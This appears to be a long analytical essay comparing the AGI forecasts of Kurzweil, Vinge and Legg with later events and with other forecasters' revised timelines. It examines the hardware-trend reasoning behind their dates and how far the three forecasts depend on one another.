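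Better models won't necessarily do better on the test. Interrogators in the study did well when they judged a candidate human because it *didn't* know something, so a machine has to hide most of what it knows. Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures how humanlike a system is, and measures intelligence only indirectly. Kurzweil, however, wrote in *The Singularity Is Near*, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, that a pass would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". The study weakens the link between passing and human-level intelligence. GPT-4.5 passed the short version while falling well short of human ability elsewhere, and a far more intelligent system could fail the long one by being too knowledgeable or too polite.

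Kurzweil has not tried to claim success on weak evidence. In 2014, some people announced that a chatbot, Eugene Goostman, had passed the Turing test. He found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript of a conversation with it, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

Kurzweil's newer version of the forecast, that AI will match the most skilled people in most respects by 2029, has no rules for judging whether it has come true. AI has already passed that level in parts of mathematics, but nobody has agreed on which fields count or how many of them make "most".

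### Vinge: are the new proofs superhuman?

Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. He says he had given AI only a 7% chance of a result like this by the end of 2027, and most AI researchers had expected it decades later. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, followed in November. Kelly and colleagues cite a version of its generalized form in Lean, a language in which computers check proofs.

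The new proofs are greater-than-human performance by any ordinary standard, since generations of very able people had tried and failed to find them. But Vinge must have wanted more than superhuman performance in one field, because a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 and in 2003 he was still waiting for the event he had predicted. The proofs are stronger evidence than a chess victory because mathematics is much broader than chess and more useful to science, but they come from the same generation of systems that miscount coffee mugs.

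People also chose the problems. Riemann posed his own conjecture, and the Clay Mathematics Institute put Navier–Stokes on its list of prize problems in 2000. Who chose them matters for Vinge's forecast, though it is arguably a poor test of intelligence, because a human mathematician who solved both would be a genius no matter who had posed them. Vinge expected that people would be unable to foresee events once superhuman intelligences were designing their own successors. That requires AI to decide what research is worth doing, or at least to do so much of it that human decisions no longer limit its speed.

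There is some evidence that this process has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress in AI about twice as fast as it used to, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. When they fitted their model to that number, it typically put AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run, at the level of a median human researcher. AI with that level of judgement is useful, but a company would still want its best people to choose the direction of research.

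The forecasters' next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best and have no AI. They expect this to happen but don't think it has yet.

Vinge thought people would probably reach superhuman intelligence by working with computers, the route he preferred, and this complicates the verdict on his prediction. A mathematician with a 2026 model can prove things that nobody could prove alone in 2024, and one could reasonably call the pair a superhuman intelligence. But Vinge also expected a break in history, and so far the wider world looks fairly ordinary. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. The event has therefore not occurred in the sense Vinge cared about. If it occurs gradually by 2030, people may well look back on the proofs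 of 2026 as an early part of it.

### What other forecasters now expect

Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, changed his estimate twice during 2026. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces the changes. In April, he thought AGI was very likely within five years and saw computing power as the main bottleneck. In June, he said three to five years, give or take a year. By October, he was saying two to three years, which means 2028 or perhaps 2029 according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

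These years are close to Legg's, but Hassabis is predicting something harder. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, which is close to Legg's full AGI. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, or between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. Hassabis is therefore at least a year or two more optimistic than Legg was before his November revision.

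The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts even more. Its main milestone used to be the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in April, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI agents were completing longer programming tasks sooner than he had expected. By August, Lifland and colleagues listed forecasts of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland was very uncertain and gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

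Then METR published its estimate about Anthropic. Even in the group's most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%. On 10 November, all the forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed development. That would fulfil the broader version of Kurzweil's forecast two years early, and probably Vinge's as well. They wrote the update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

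Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replied that people were changing their minds too fast. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. His main objection is that they concern only the automation of AI research. Many people who predict later dates already accept that AI may soon do such research, but they think obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data will slow progress in other kinds of work. Evidence from inside an AI company doesn't address that belief. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration, in which case AI itself accounts for less of it.

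Others moved towards the early dates. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many sceptics remain.

Larger groups of forecasters give later years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the average forecast on Metaculus in February 2026 was a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates had moved two years later over the preceding year, although in 2020 the median had been fifty years away.

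The latest date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which confirms a median of 2050. The institute asked its panel how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The date therefore depends on expert opinion as well as on machines, and experts may take years to agree. As Lee notes, the survey ran from 20 April to 11 May, before the autumn's proofs and METR's report.

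| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, October 2026 (澎湃新闻) | All the cognitive capabilities of the human mind | Two to three years |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues) | Better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
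| Metaculus, February 2026 (80,000 Hours) | AGI, under four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel, April to May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most panellists agree that AI beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median of 2050 |

### How much of the gap comes from definitions?

Changing the definition moves a single person's date, but by six years at most for Kokotajlo and Legg. In August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 for the automated coder and about the end of 2028 for the superhuman AI researcher, roughly 13 months later. Legg expects the step from minimal to full AGI to take three to six years.

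Forecasts also differ between people who use the same definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model, yet their August medians for the automated coder were 26 months apart, twice the difference that the harder milestone made to Kokotajlo's own median.

The panel's standard, beating the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, is probably no higher than Legg's full AGI. By Legg's estimate, the panel's stricter definition would therefore explain about six of the 22 years between 2028 and 2050. This figure is rough because someone who expects slow progress would also expect a longer wait between the two levels.

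The AI Futures Project's November forecast is an even clearer case. Its standard, better than top experts at virtually everything, demands more skill than the panel's, yet its date is some twenty years earlier. On its own, that difference in definitions would have made the forecast's date later than the panel's. The panel's limit on costs, its requirement that most members agree and the early date of its survey may explain part of the gap. The rest must be disagreement about how fast AI will improve, particularly about whether machines that can do AI research will soon be able to do everyone else's work too.

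## What reasoning produced the dates, and how has it held up?

All three dates rest on the falling price of computing. Kurzweil, Vinge and Legg thought that computers would match the processing power of a human brain early in this century, and that people would find the right software around then or some years later. Many critics accepted the hardware forecast but rejected the dates, because they saw no reason why a fast machine should help anyone discover how intelligence works.

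One of those critics, Gwern Branwen, later became a leading advocate of the argument. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), he recalls reading Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec in the mid-2000s and finding their view ludicrous. He thought that good algorithms needed deep mathematical insight, which buying a supercomputer would not provide. Over the next decade he watched neural networks succeed at one task after another as researchers gave them more data and more graphics chips. He treated GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, as the crucial test, because it was much larger than GPT-2 and should have been unimpressive if size mattered little. When he saw its results, he decided that "Legg and Moravec and Kurzweil were right".

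Branwen thinks computing power leads to new algorithms because researchers find most of their ideas by trial and error, and a laboratory with more computing power can try more things. He says their papers present the results as products of careful thought, which misleads other researchers about what matters. He says DeepMind trained many versions of its game-playing program AlphaZero and noticed that the better ones needed less and less explicit search. Legg gave two similar reasons in 2009. Faster computers help people look for algorithms, and they also make less efficient algorithms usable.

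If this is correct, the price of computing determines how fast both software and hardware improve. The three men would then have identified the main cause of progress decades in advance, while most of the field was looking for better ideas. This is the argument that their dates reflected insight, and each step in it implies predictions that we can now check.

### Kurzweil's calculation

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, first estimated the brain's computing capacity. He assumed that it has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. Multiplying these gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he considered a conservatively high estimate.

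He then asked when $1,000 would buy that much computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that the doubling time had itself shrunk, from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. The curve he fitted to the data gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y as

10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 2000, the exponent is 9.4, which means about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The curve reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ late in 2023.

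Kurzweil wasn't entirely consistent about 2023. Elsewhere in the same essay he expected personal computers to match the brain by around 2020. He gave 2020 again in a *Forbes* piece, which The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) summarizes, but by then he required only 10¹⁶ calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, also uses the lower figure but keeps 2023. Keeping the date looks like a mistake, but halving the requirement moves it by only about eleven months.

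In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil wrote that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020 and that people would have "largely mastered" the software of intelligence by 2029. He therefore expected the software six to nine years after the hardware, depending on which of his hardware dates we use.

Nobody knows how many calculations a brain really performs, or whether that is even a good way to measure it. Kurzweil's formula shows how much an error would matter:

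| Calculations per second in a brain | When $1,000 buys them |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁴ (100 times fewer than Kurzweil's estimate) | Mid-2017 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ (his estimate) | Late 2023 |
| 2 × 10¹⁸ (100 times more) | Mid-2029 |

An error of a factor of 100 therefore moves the hardware date by about six years, which is also the figure Kurzweil gives. Its effect on the date of human-level AI depends on how people develop the software. Kurzweil expected researchers to study the brain while computers improved. If both happen at the same time, the hardware could arrive six years late, in 2029, just as the software is ready. But if researchers need powerful computers to find the software by experiment, as Branwen believes they do, human-level AI is also delayed by six years, from 2029 to 2035.

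Kurzweil used the same sort of arithmetic to answer critics. In a discussion printed as *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that an error by a factor of a thousand would delay his date by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen, and a factor of a billion by only twenty-six.

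His reply is correct if computing power per dollar keeps doubling in a year or less. If it doubles every two years, underestimating the brain's computing power by a factor of 100 would delay the date by 13 years, and underestimating it by a factor of a billion would delay it by 60.

The choice of $1,000 is also hard to defend. A laboratory can spend a million dollars on a computer, and by Kurzweil's formula that would have bought a brain's worth of computing in 2014. He expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010. Cheap machines may matter because they let thousands of researchers experiment, but he didn't base his date on any estimate of how many researchers or experiments human-level AI would take.

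The weakest step is the one from hardware to software. Kurzweil repeatedly acknowledged that a fast computer was not enough. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, he argued that the software would still come in time because the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of brain scans were doubling about once a year, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. He still reasoned this way when O'Keefe asked him, in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), how long it would take to build a working artificial brain. He answered 2029 and explained that hardware and software were both improving exponentially.

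As AI Impacts points out, Kurzweil never measured this software progress in years. We can calculate when a quantity that doubles annually will reach a target only if we know its starting value and the target. Kurzweil had both numbers for hardware, though the target was a guess, but he had neither for software. The year 2029 therefore comes from a judgement about brain research rather than from the most famous part of his argument.

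### Vinge's four routes and one trend

Vinge did much less arithmetic. He wrote that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he based his thirty-year forecast largely on that trend. He also reported that most experts at the 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power, which gives 2002 to 2032. Vinge didn't say that he got his own range of 2005 to 2030 from this estimate, but the two are so close that he probably had it in mind.

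If computers might not equal brains until 2032, Vinge's upper limit of 2030 was too early by his own reasoning. He expected the software to take many false starts and experiments, so machine intelligence would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains.

Vinge was more original about how superhuman intelligence might come about. He described four routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He took the number of routes as another reason for confidence. That reason is weaker than it seems, because he acknowledged that every route except biology depends largely on better hardware. If chips had stopped improving in 2000, the other three would have stalled together, leaving only biology, which he wrote much less about.

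Vinge called the use of computers to strengthen human thinking "intelligence amplification", and thought researchers neglected it. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, and wanted artists to work with graphics programs that complement their own taste. He noted that even a nerve connection carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to choose words from menus. He also suggested experiments on animal embryos whose brains would develop with access to simulated neural structures.

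Vinge thought the use of the Internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing fastest of all the projects on this list and might bring the singularity "before anything else". AI has since come much further than the other three routes. The Internet contributed greatly to AI in a way Vinge didn't describe, by supplying most of the text from which today's language models learned.

### Legg's hints from the brain

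By 2009, Legg thought he could say more about the software. He was then at the Gatsby Unit, a centre for theoretical neuroscience in London, and reading a lot of brain research. On Halloween that year, he gave a talk whose last slide described a scenario for the early 2020s. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, lists the scenario's three assumptions. Desktop computers would reach a petaflop (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second). Researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced what deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, could do. And scientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

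Legg expected that many groups would then be building brain-like AGI, and that those with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. The slide ended with one big problem, which was that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make such a system safe. Wood called this prospect a nightmare.

The talk also shows how far he was extrapolating. Its example of a general learning program, MC-AIXI, could learn on its own to play tic-tac-toe and a simple version of Pac-Man, and was just starting on draughts.

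His December post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, develops the same argument. He predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" in determining whether AGI was possible, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

Legg thought the brain resembled a sensible AGI design built around reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. The brain seems to use a version called temporal difference learning, which compares the reward it expected with what it now expects or receives, and uses the difference to adjust its predictions. People had often told Legg that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, and he thought the brain's use of it was good evidence against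 them. He argued that each such clue from the brain greatly narrowed the range of designs researchers had to search. Leading experts assured him that they would understand the part of the brain involved in reinforcement learning within ten years.

The cortex was a harder problem. This outer layer of the brain handles perception, language and much of our thinking, and Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to be useful. But he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models able to "essentially fill the role of cortex" in an AGI. These models would learn to represent the world in layers, from simple features to abstract ideas, and to predict how things change over time. He named several candidate methods, including deep belief networks. Legg only needed to know roughly what the brain's parts do, so that engineers could build something else to do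 the same jobs, whereas Kurzweil wanted to copy the brain.

In 2023, Legg gave Patel a rather different account of his reasoning. He said Kurzweil's book had convinced him around 2001 that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would make algorithms that can use large amounts of both very valuable, so people would look for them and probably find some. Better algorithms would then make data and computing more valuable and attract more investment. He worked out that it should become possible during the 2020s to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. He expected "big things" to start happening then, and eventually to unlock AGI.

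This is an excellent description of what happened, but neither Legg's 2009 post nor Wood's report of his talk contains the argument about data. Both discuss supercomputers and the brain, which hardly feature in the account he gave Patel. Legg may well have held both views in 2009 and written down only one. Still, an explanation he gave in 2023, after language models had succeeded, is much weaker evidence of foresight than one published in 2009.

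Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis is stronger written evidence. Patel reminded him that he had suggested in it measuring a machine's intelligence by how well it compresses text or fills in missing words, which is close to how companies now train language models. Legg agreed that events had followed the thesis closely. In the theory he had worked on, a sufficiently good predictor of sequences is most of what a general intelligence needs, and search and rewards can be added to it.

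### Computers improved, but more slowly than Kurzweil expected

The supercomputer figures in this table come from the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by their speed on a standard test called LINPACK. The Blue Gene figure comes from Kurzweil's 2005 *Forbes* piece. The $1,000 and desktop figures use the RTX 5090, a graphics card Nvidia launched in January 2025 for $1,999.

| Forecast | What happened |
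|---|---|
| IBM's Blue Gene reaches 10¹⁵ calculations per second by 2005 (Kurzweil, 2001) | It had reached 10¹⁴ in August 2005 |
| A supercomputer reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2010 (Kurzweil, 2001) | One did in June 2013 |
| $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ by 2020 or 2023 (Kurzweil, 2001) | In 2025 it bought between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.7 × 10¹⁵, depending on the precision of the arithmetic |
| The fastest supercomputer reaches about 10¹⁸ by 2020 (Legg, 2009) | 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, then 10¹⁸ in 2022 |
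| The fastest supercomputer reaches 10²⁰ before 2030 (Legg, 2009) | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in November 2025 |
| Desktop computers reach 10¹⁵ by the early 2020s (Legg, 2009) | In 2025 one card managed 10¹⁴ at ordinary precision and over 10¹⁵ at the lowest |

All of Kurzweil's forecasts were too early, and the one his argument depends on missed by a factor of at least 12. Legg's forecast for 2020 was off by only two years, after a decade in which the fastest machine had become several hundred times faster. Legg's 2030 forecast will almost certainly fail, because the fastest machine would have to become 55 times faster in four years.

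Kurzweil describes the trend as a success. In a March 2025 talk in Barcelona, included in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that the amount of computing a dollar buys had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is 56 doublings in about 85 years, or one every 18 months. He was right that the growth would continue through several changes of technology. But in 2001 he had expected yearly doublings that would keep getting faster, and his formula gives a gain roughly ten times larger over the same period.

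He correctly foresaw the kind of hardware that would matter. He wrote in 2001 that calculations for neural networks would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones on suitable hardware. Legg had evidence of this by 2009, when he read that graphics cards trained deep belief networks about 100 times faster than normal processors. Modern AI chips go further, doing huge numbers of simple, imprecise calculations in parallel.

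AI companies made up for the slower fall in prices by spending far more. In 2024, xAI built a machine from 100,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Together, the chips could in theory reach Legg's 10²⁰ operations per second, years before his deadline. That figure isn't comparable with a LINPACK score, however.

Legg's claim that computing power would stop being the constraint has held up less well. Companies still compete fiercely for chips, and as late as April 2026 his colleague Hassabis considered computing power the main bottleneck. In 2009 Legg did say that more computing power would remain important for finding algorithms, but he was wrong to expect the algorithms themselves to be the main difficulty. They turned out to be fairly simple and needed enormous amounts of computing to work well.

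### Nobody copied the brain

Kurzweil described brain scanning as the "most compelling" way to get the software. Someone could freeze a brain, cut it into very thin slices and record every connection. Later, billions of robots the size of blood cells would map a living brain by travelling through its capillaries. He expected such robots to be practical by 2030.

Kurzweil gave dates for several steps toward human-level AI. He predicted that people would be able to scan an entire human brain by 2020 to 2025, according to *'Human' machines*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of his 1999 book. A later list of his forecasts in Computerwoche includes computers simulating a whole human brain by 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he expected researchers to have reverse-engineered the brain by 2029 and used what they learned to build an AI that could pass as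 human.

None of the steps due by 2025 happened on time. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The human brain has around 86 billion, about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map alone isn't enough to explain how a brain works.

In deep learning, engineers set up a large network of simple units with random connection strengths and have it predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to make the right word more likely. Over trillions of words, the network picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The units are loosely inspired by neurons, but no one needed a brain scan to build the system.

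In the 2001 essay, just before the passage on brain scanning, Kurzweil wrote that people could train computers to understand language, using massively parallel neural networks and other methods. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of the century, after which "all of the world's literature" would be available to them. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, so the forecast was very good on both method and timing.

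However, it was one of several scenarios, and he favoured another. In his 2008 article for Scientific American, he mentions neural networks as one possible approach, then says that people will "ultimately" program intelligence by copying the brain. He expressed the same preference in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), where he compared reverse-engineering the brain to the Human Genome Project, and in Edge's *The Singularity*, where he expected researchers to devise new models "largely by understanding how the brain works". He should get only partial credit for including the right method, because listing several made that more likely.

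Legg's guess about the cortex was better. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, within his ten years. His open-ended list of candidate methods didn't include it, but it fits his general description of a layered model that learns to predict sequences. By 2023 he was comparing the connection strengths in such a model to the synapses of the cortex. His complaint then was that models lacked an equivalent of the hippocampus, which lets people remember a specific event after a single experience. This suggests he thought the cortex problem was largely solved.

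Legg was half right about reinforcement learning. It is now an important part of training advanced models, but engineers didn't need a full explanation of how the brain does it. The biggest advance came from training models to predict text.

### The proto-AGI that was due in 2019

Legg's 2011 forecast of a proto-AGI within eight years is a useful test because its deadline, the end of 2019, has passed. The forecast required a single system that combined learned vision, hearing, movement and language. By the deadline, researchers had built learned systems for each ability separately, but no system combined all four. The closest match came in May 2022, when Legg's company, DeepMind, published Gato. The same network, with the same connection strengths, could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and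 it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them.

Gato had vision, language and movement but no hearing. It learned mostly by imitating recordings of experts and had limited ability to handle new problems. When its makers held back one Atari game from training, they found that experience with the others helped little. Gato therefore doesn't meet Legg's forecast on a strict reading, and even on a looser one it came more than two years late.

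Legg predicted that he would see a system like Gato, so he also had to predict whether researchers would be willing to build one. Gato therefore counts as late even if a laboratory could have built something like it in 2019 by really trying. Still, in 2011 a delay of this size would have seemed trivial to most of his critics, who doubted that anyone would build such a thing for decades. If we stretch the rest of his forecast by the same proportion, human-level AI moves from 2028 to about 2033, which is within the 90% interval he gave in 2009.

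In 2011, he was also asked for a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. He suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from raw sights and sounds and transfer its understanding between them, though he said only that "we'll be getting close" at that point. Gato played the games but didn't show that transfer.

Branwen remembers Legg's forecasts as more accurate than they were. He recalls Legg predicting a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. The first matches Legg's proto-AGI forecast, but Legg's posts from 2009 and 2011 give 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AGI itself. Agents of a sort did arrive in 2025, but human-level AGI did not.

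### Does it matter that the route was wrong?

Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029 because he thought people would have decoded the brain by then. They won't have, so even if AI reaches human level in 2029, his explanation for the date will have been wrong. Critics could then say that his accurate prediction is no reason to trust his next one.

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that cheaper computing was going to make some method work, and that it didn't much matter which. Branwen's change of mind supports this. He had expected progress to depend on rare insights, but then he saw simple methods improve steadily as people gave them more computing power.

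The failure of brain scanning is a problem for the broadest version of this reply. Kurzweil believed that computing power would drive scanning too, since sharper images take a lot of computation. Computers improved, but maps of the human brain fell far behind. Cheap computing evidently doesn't advance every technology. It helped methods that learn from large amounts of data, and Legg's 2008 thesis is closer to those methods than Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain is.

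The computing trend also fits better than it does in Kurzweil's own figures if the computation used to train an AI model is compared with what a brain performs over 30 years. Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for a brain comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ by the age of 30. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about the same number of operations to train GPT-4, the 2023 model that persuaded many people to take AGI seriously. The match is striking, but it is easy to find one after the event. A different age, or a brain estimate 100 times higher or lower, would have given a different answer, and GPT-4 was not AGI.

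The more direct test is to repeat Kurzweil's calculation with actual prices. In 2025, $1,000 bought at most 1.7 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second, about a twelfth of his estimate for the brain. If that figure doubles every 18 months, $1,000 will buy enough computing to match his estimate in about 2030, or in about 2038 if the calculations are done at ordinary precision. If we add his gap of six to nine years for software, his method gives a date for human-level AI between 2036 and 2047.

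Kurzweil's published calculation therefore no longer supports 2029, but AGI could still arrive before $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing. AI companies don't limit themselves to $1,000 computers, and the software arrived before the cheap hardware did. Kurzweil included growing spending in his mathematical model of why computers improve. If he is right about the year, it will be because companies spent billions of dollars on learning systems well before an ordinary person could afford that much computing.

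The hardware argument supports a rough period better than a specific year. It gave good reasons to expect major progress in the early twenty-first century, at a time when many experts expected a much longer wait. Kurzweil recalled in his 2025 talk that most of the several hundred experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought AGI would take a hundred years. But at the actual rate of progress, an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date ten years earlier or later, even before considering software, so the calculation is too imprecise to favor 2029 over 2039.

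## Are these three forecasts or one?

Together, the forecasts of 2028, 2029 and 2030 are worth less than two independent forecasts. All three men extrapolated the falling price of computing. Vinge relied on an estimate by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, of when computers would match the brain, and Kurzweil used Moravec's work too. Legg started forecasting after he read Kurzweil. Still, no document shows that any of them copied another's year, and other people who started from much the same figures reached dates decades apart.

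### Good's argument and Moravec's numbers

Vinge quotes at length an argument that I. J. Good made in 1965. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

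This argument doesn't imply a year. Good guessed that the machine would come before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge reprinted that guess in 1993 and kept the argument, but gave a range that ended thirty years later. Branwen traces the general idea back to Samuel Butler, who in 1863 described machines developing until they were autonomous. An idea that old can't explain why several people settled on the late 2020s.

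Moravec supplied the numbers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls counting the switching operations in a brain and getting about 10¹² per second. AI researchers had been using computers that managed 10⁶ for twenty years, so people thought his estimate horribly pessimistic. He first wrote it up in 1974, with a chart showing the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade. By 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he thought engineers could close the millionfold gap in ten years and that machines might equal people "by the next decade".

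Moravec's later method started from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that the retina makes a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

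Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) used the same billion for the retina but put the whole brain at only 10¹³, the figure from his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The tenfold increase therefore came entirely from a new guess about how much more the brain does than the retina. By 1999 his estimate was a hundred times what it had been in the 1970s, and computers had improved by about as much. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* still describes personal computers as a million times too weak.

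In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028, the same year as Legg's forecast. Readers disagree about whether he meant intelligent machines or only the hardware for them. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a table of old forecasts, lists the book under 2010. Vinge cites *Mind Children* for the view that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, and his own range ends in 2030, the year Moravec gave for the personal computer.

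Both 2028 and 2030 were in print more than a decade before Kurzweil and Legg made their forecasts. That could be a coincidence, since Moravec named several years, but it makes him a more likely common source than Good.

### What each man took from the others

Forecasters can depend on each other by using the same data, using the same model to turn data into a date, or copying another forecaster's date. A copied date adds no evidence to the original. Forecasters who share only data can still correct each other's reasoning, and those who share only a model can still find that different data produce different dates.

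Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on the same data, the trend in computer hardware, and both knew Moravec's version of it. Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* appears on a website of Kurzweil's writings, and in *The Singularity Is Near* Kurzweil used Moravec's retina calculation as one of his estimates of the brain's computing power. Moravec also noticed that progress was speeding up. He thought computing power per dollar had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every eighteen months during the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. Kurzweil built his formula on the same pattern.

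Kurzweil and Vinge shared only part of a model. Both expected the software to follow once the hardware was good enough, but Kurzweil expected it to come from copying the brain, while Vinge expected a lot of trial and error and thought people might reach superhuman intelligence by another route. There is no sign that either copied the other's date. Vinge's 1993 reference list includes Good and Moravec but not Kurzweil's 1990 book. Kurzweil could have borrowed from Vinge when he settled on 2029, but that year was already within the 2020 to 2070 range he had published three years before Vinge's essay.

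Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts are the most closely connected. Legg told Patel that he took the exponential growth of computing power and data from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and worked out the rest, including the date, himself. If so, the two forecasts share data and part of a model.

Several things support Legg. His first date was 2025, and someone copying Kurzweil would have said 2029. He also checked one of Kurzweil's main claims, that computing power was growing double-exponentially, meaning that the rate of growth was itself growing. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he writes that he had always been a bit sceptical of this. After collecting figures for supercomputers himself, he saw some evidence for it but doubted that it would last much longer. He also had evidence too recent for Kurzweil's 1999 book. Wood reports that in his 2009 Halloween talk, Legg described new genetically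 modified mice in which researchers could switch parts of the brain's reward system on and off to learn what each part did.

On the other hand, Legg had seen the year 2029 before he chose his own. He explained his reasoning in an interview more than twenty years later, and no written record of it from the time has come to light. Someone who has just read a persuasive book that predicts 2029 may well work out his own answer and still end up closer to 2029 than he would have otherwise. The evidence suggests that Legg and Kurzweil used the same data and partly the same model. It doesn't show that Legg copied Kurzweil's date, but it can't rule out that the date influenced him.

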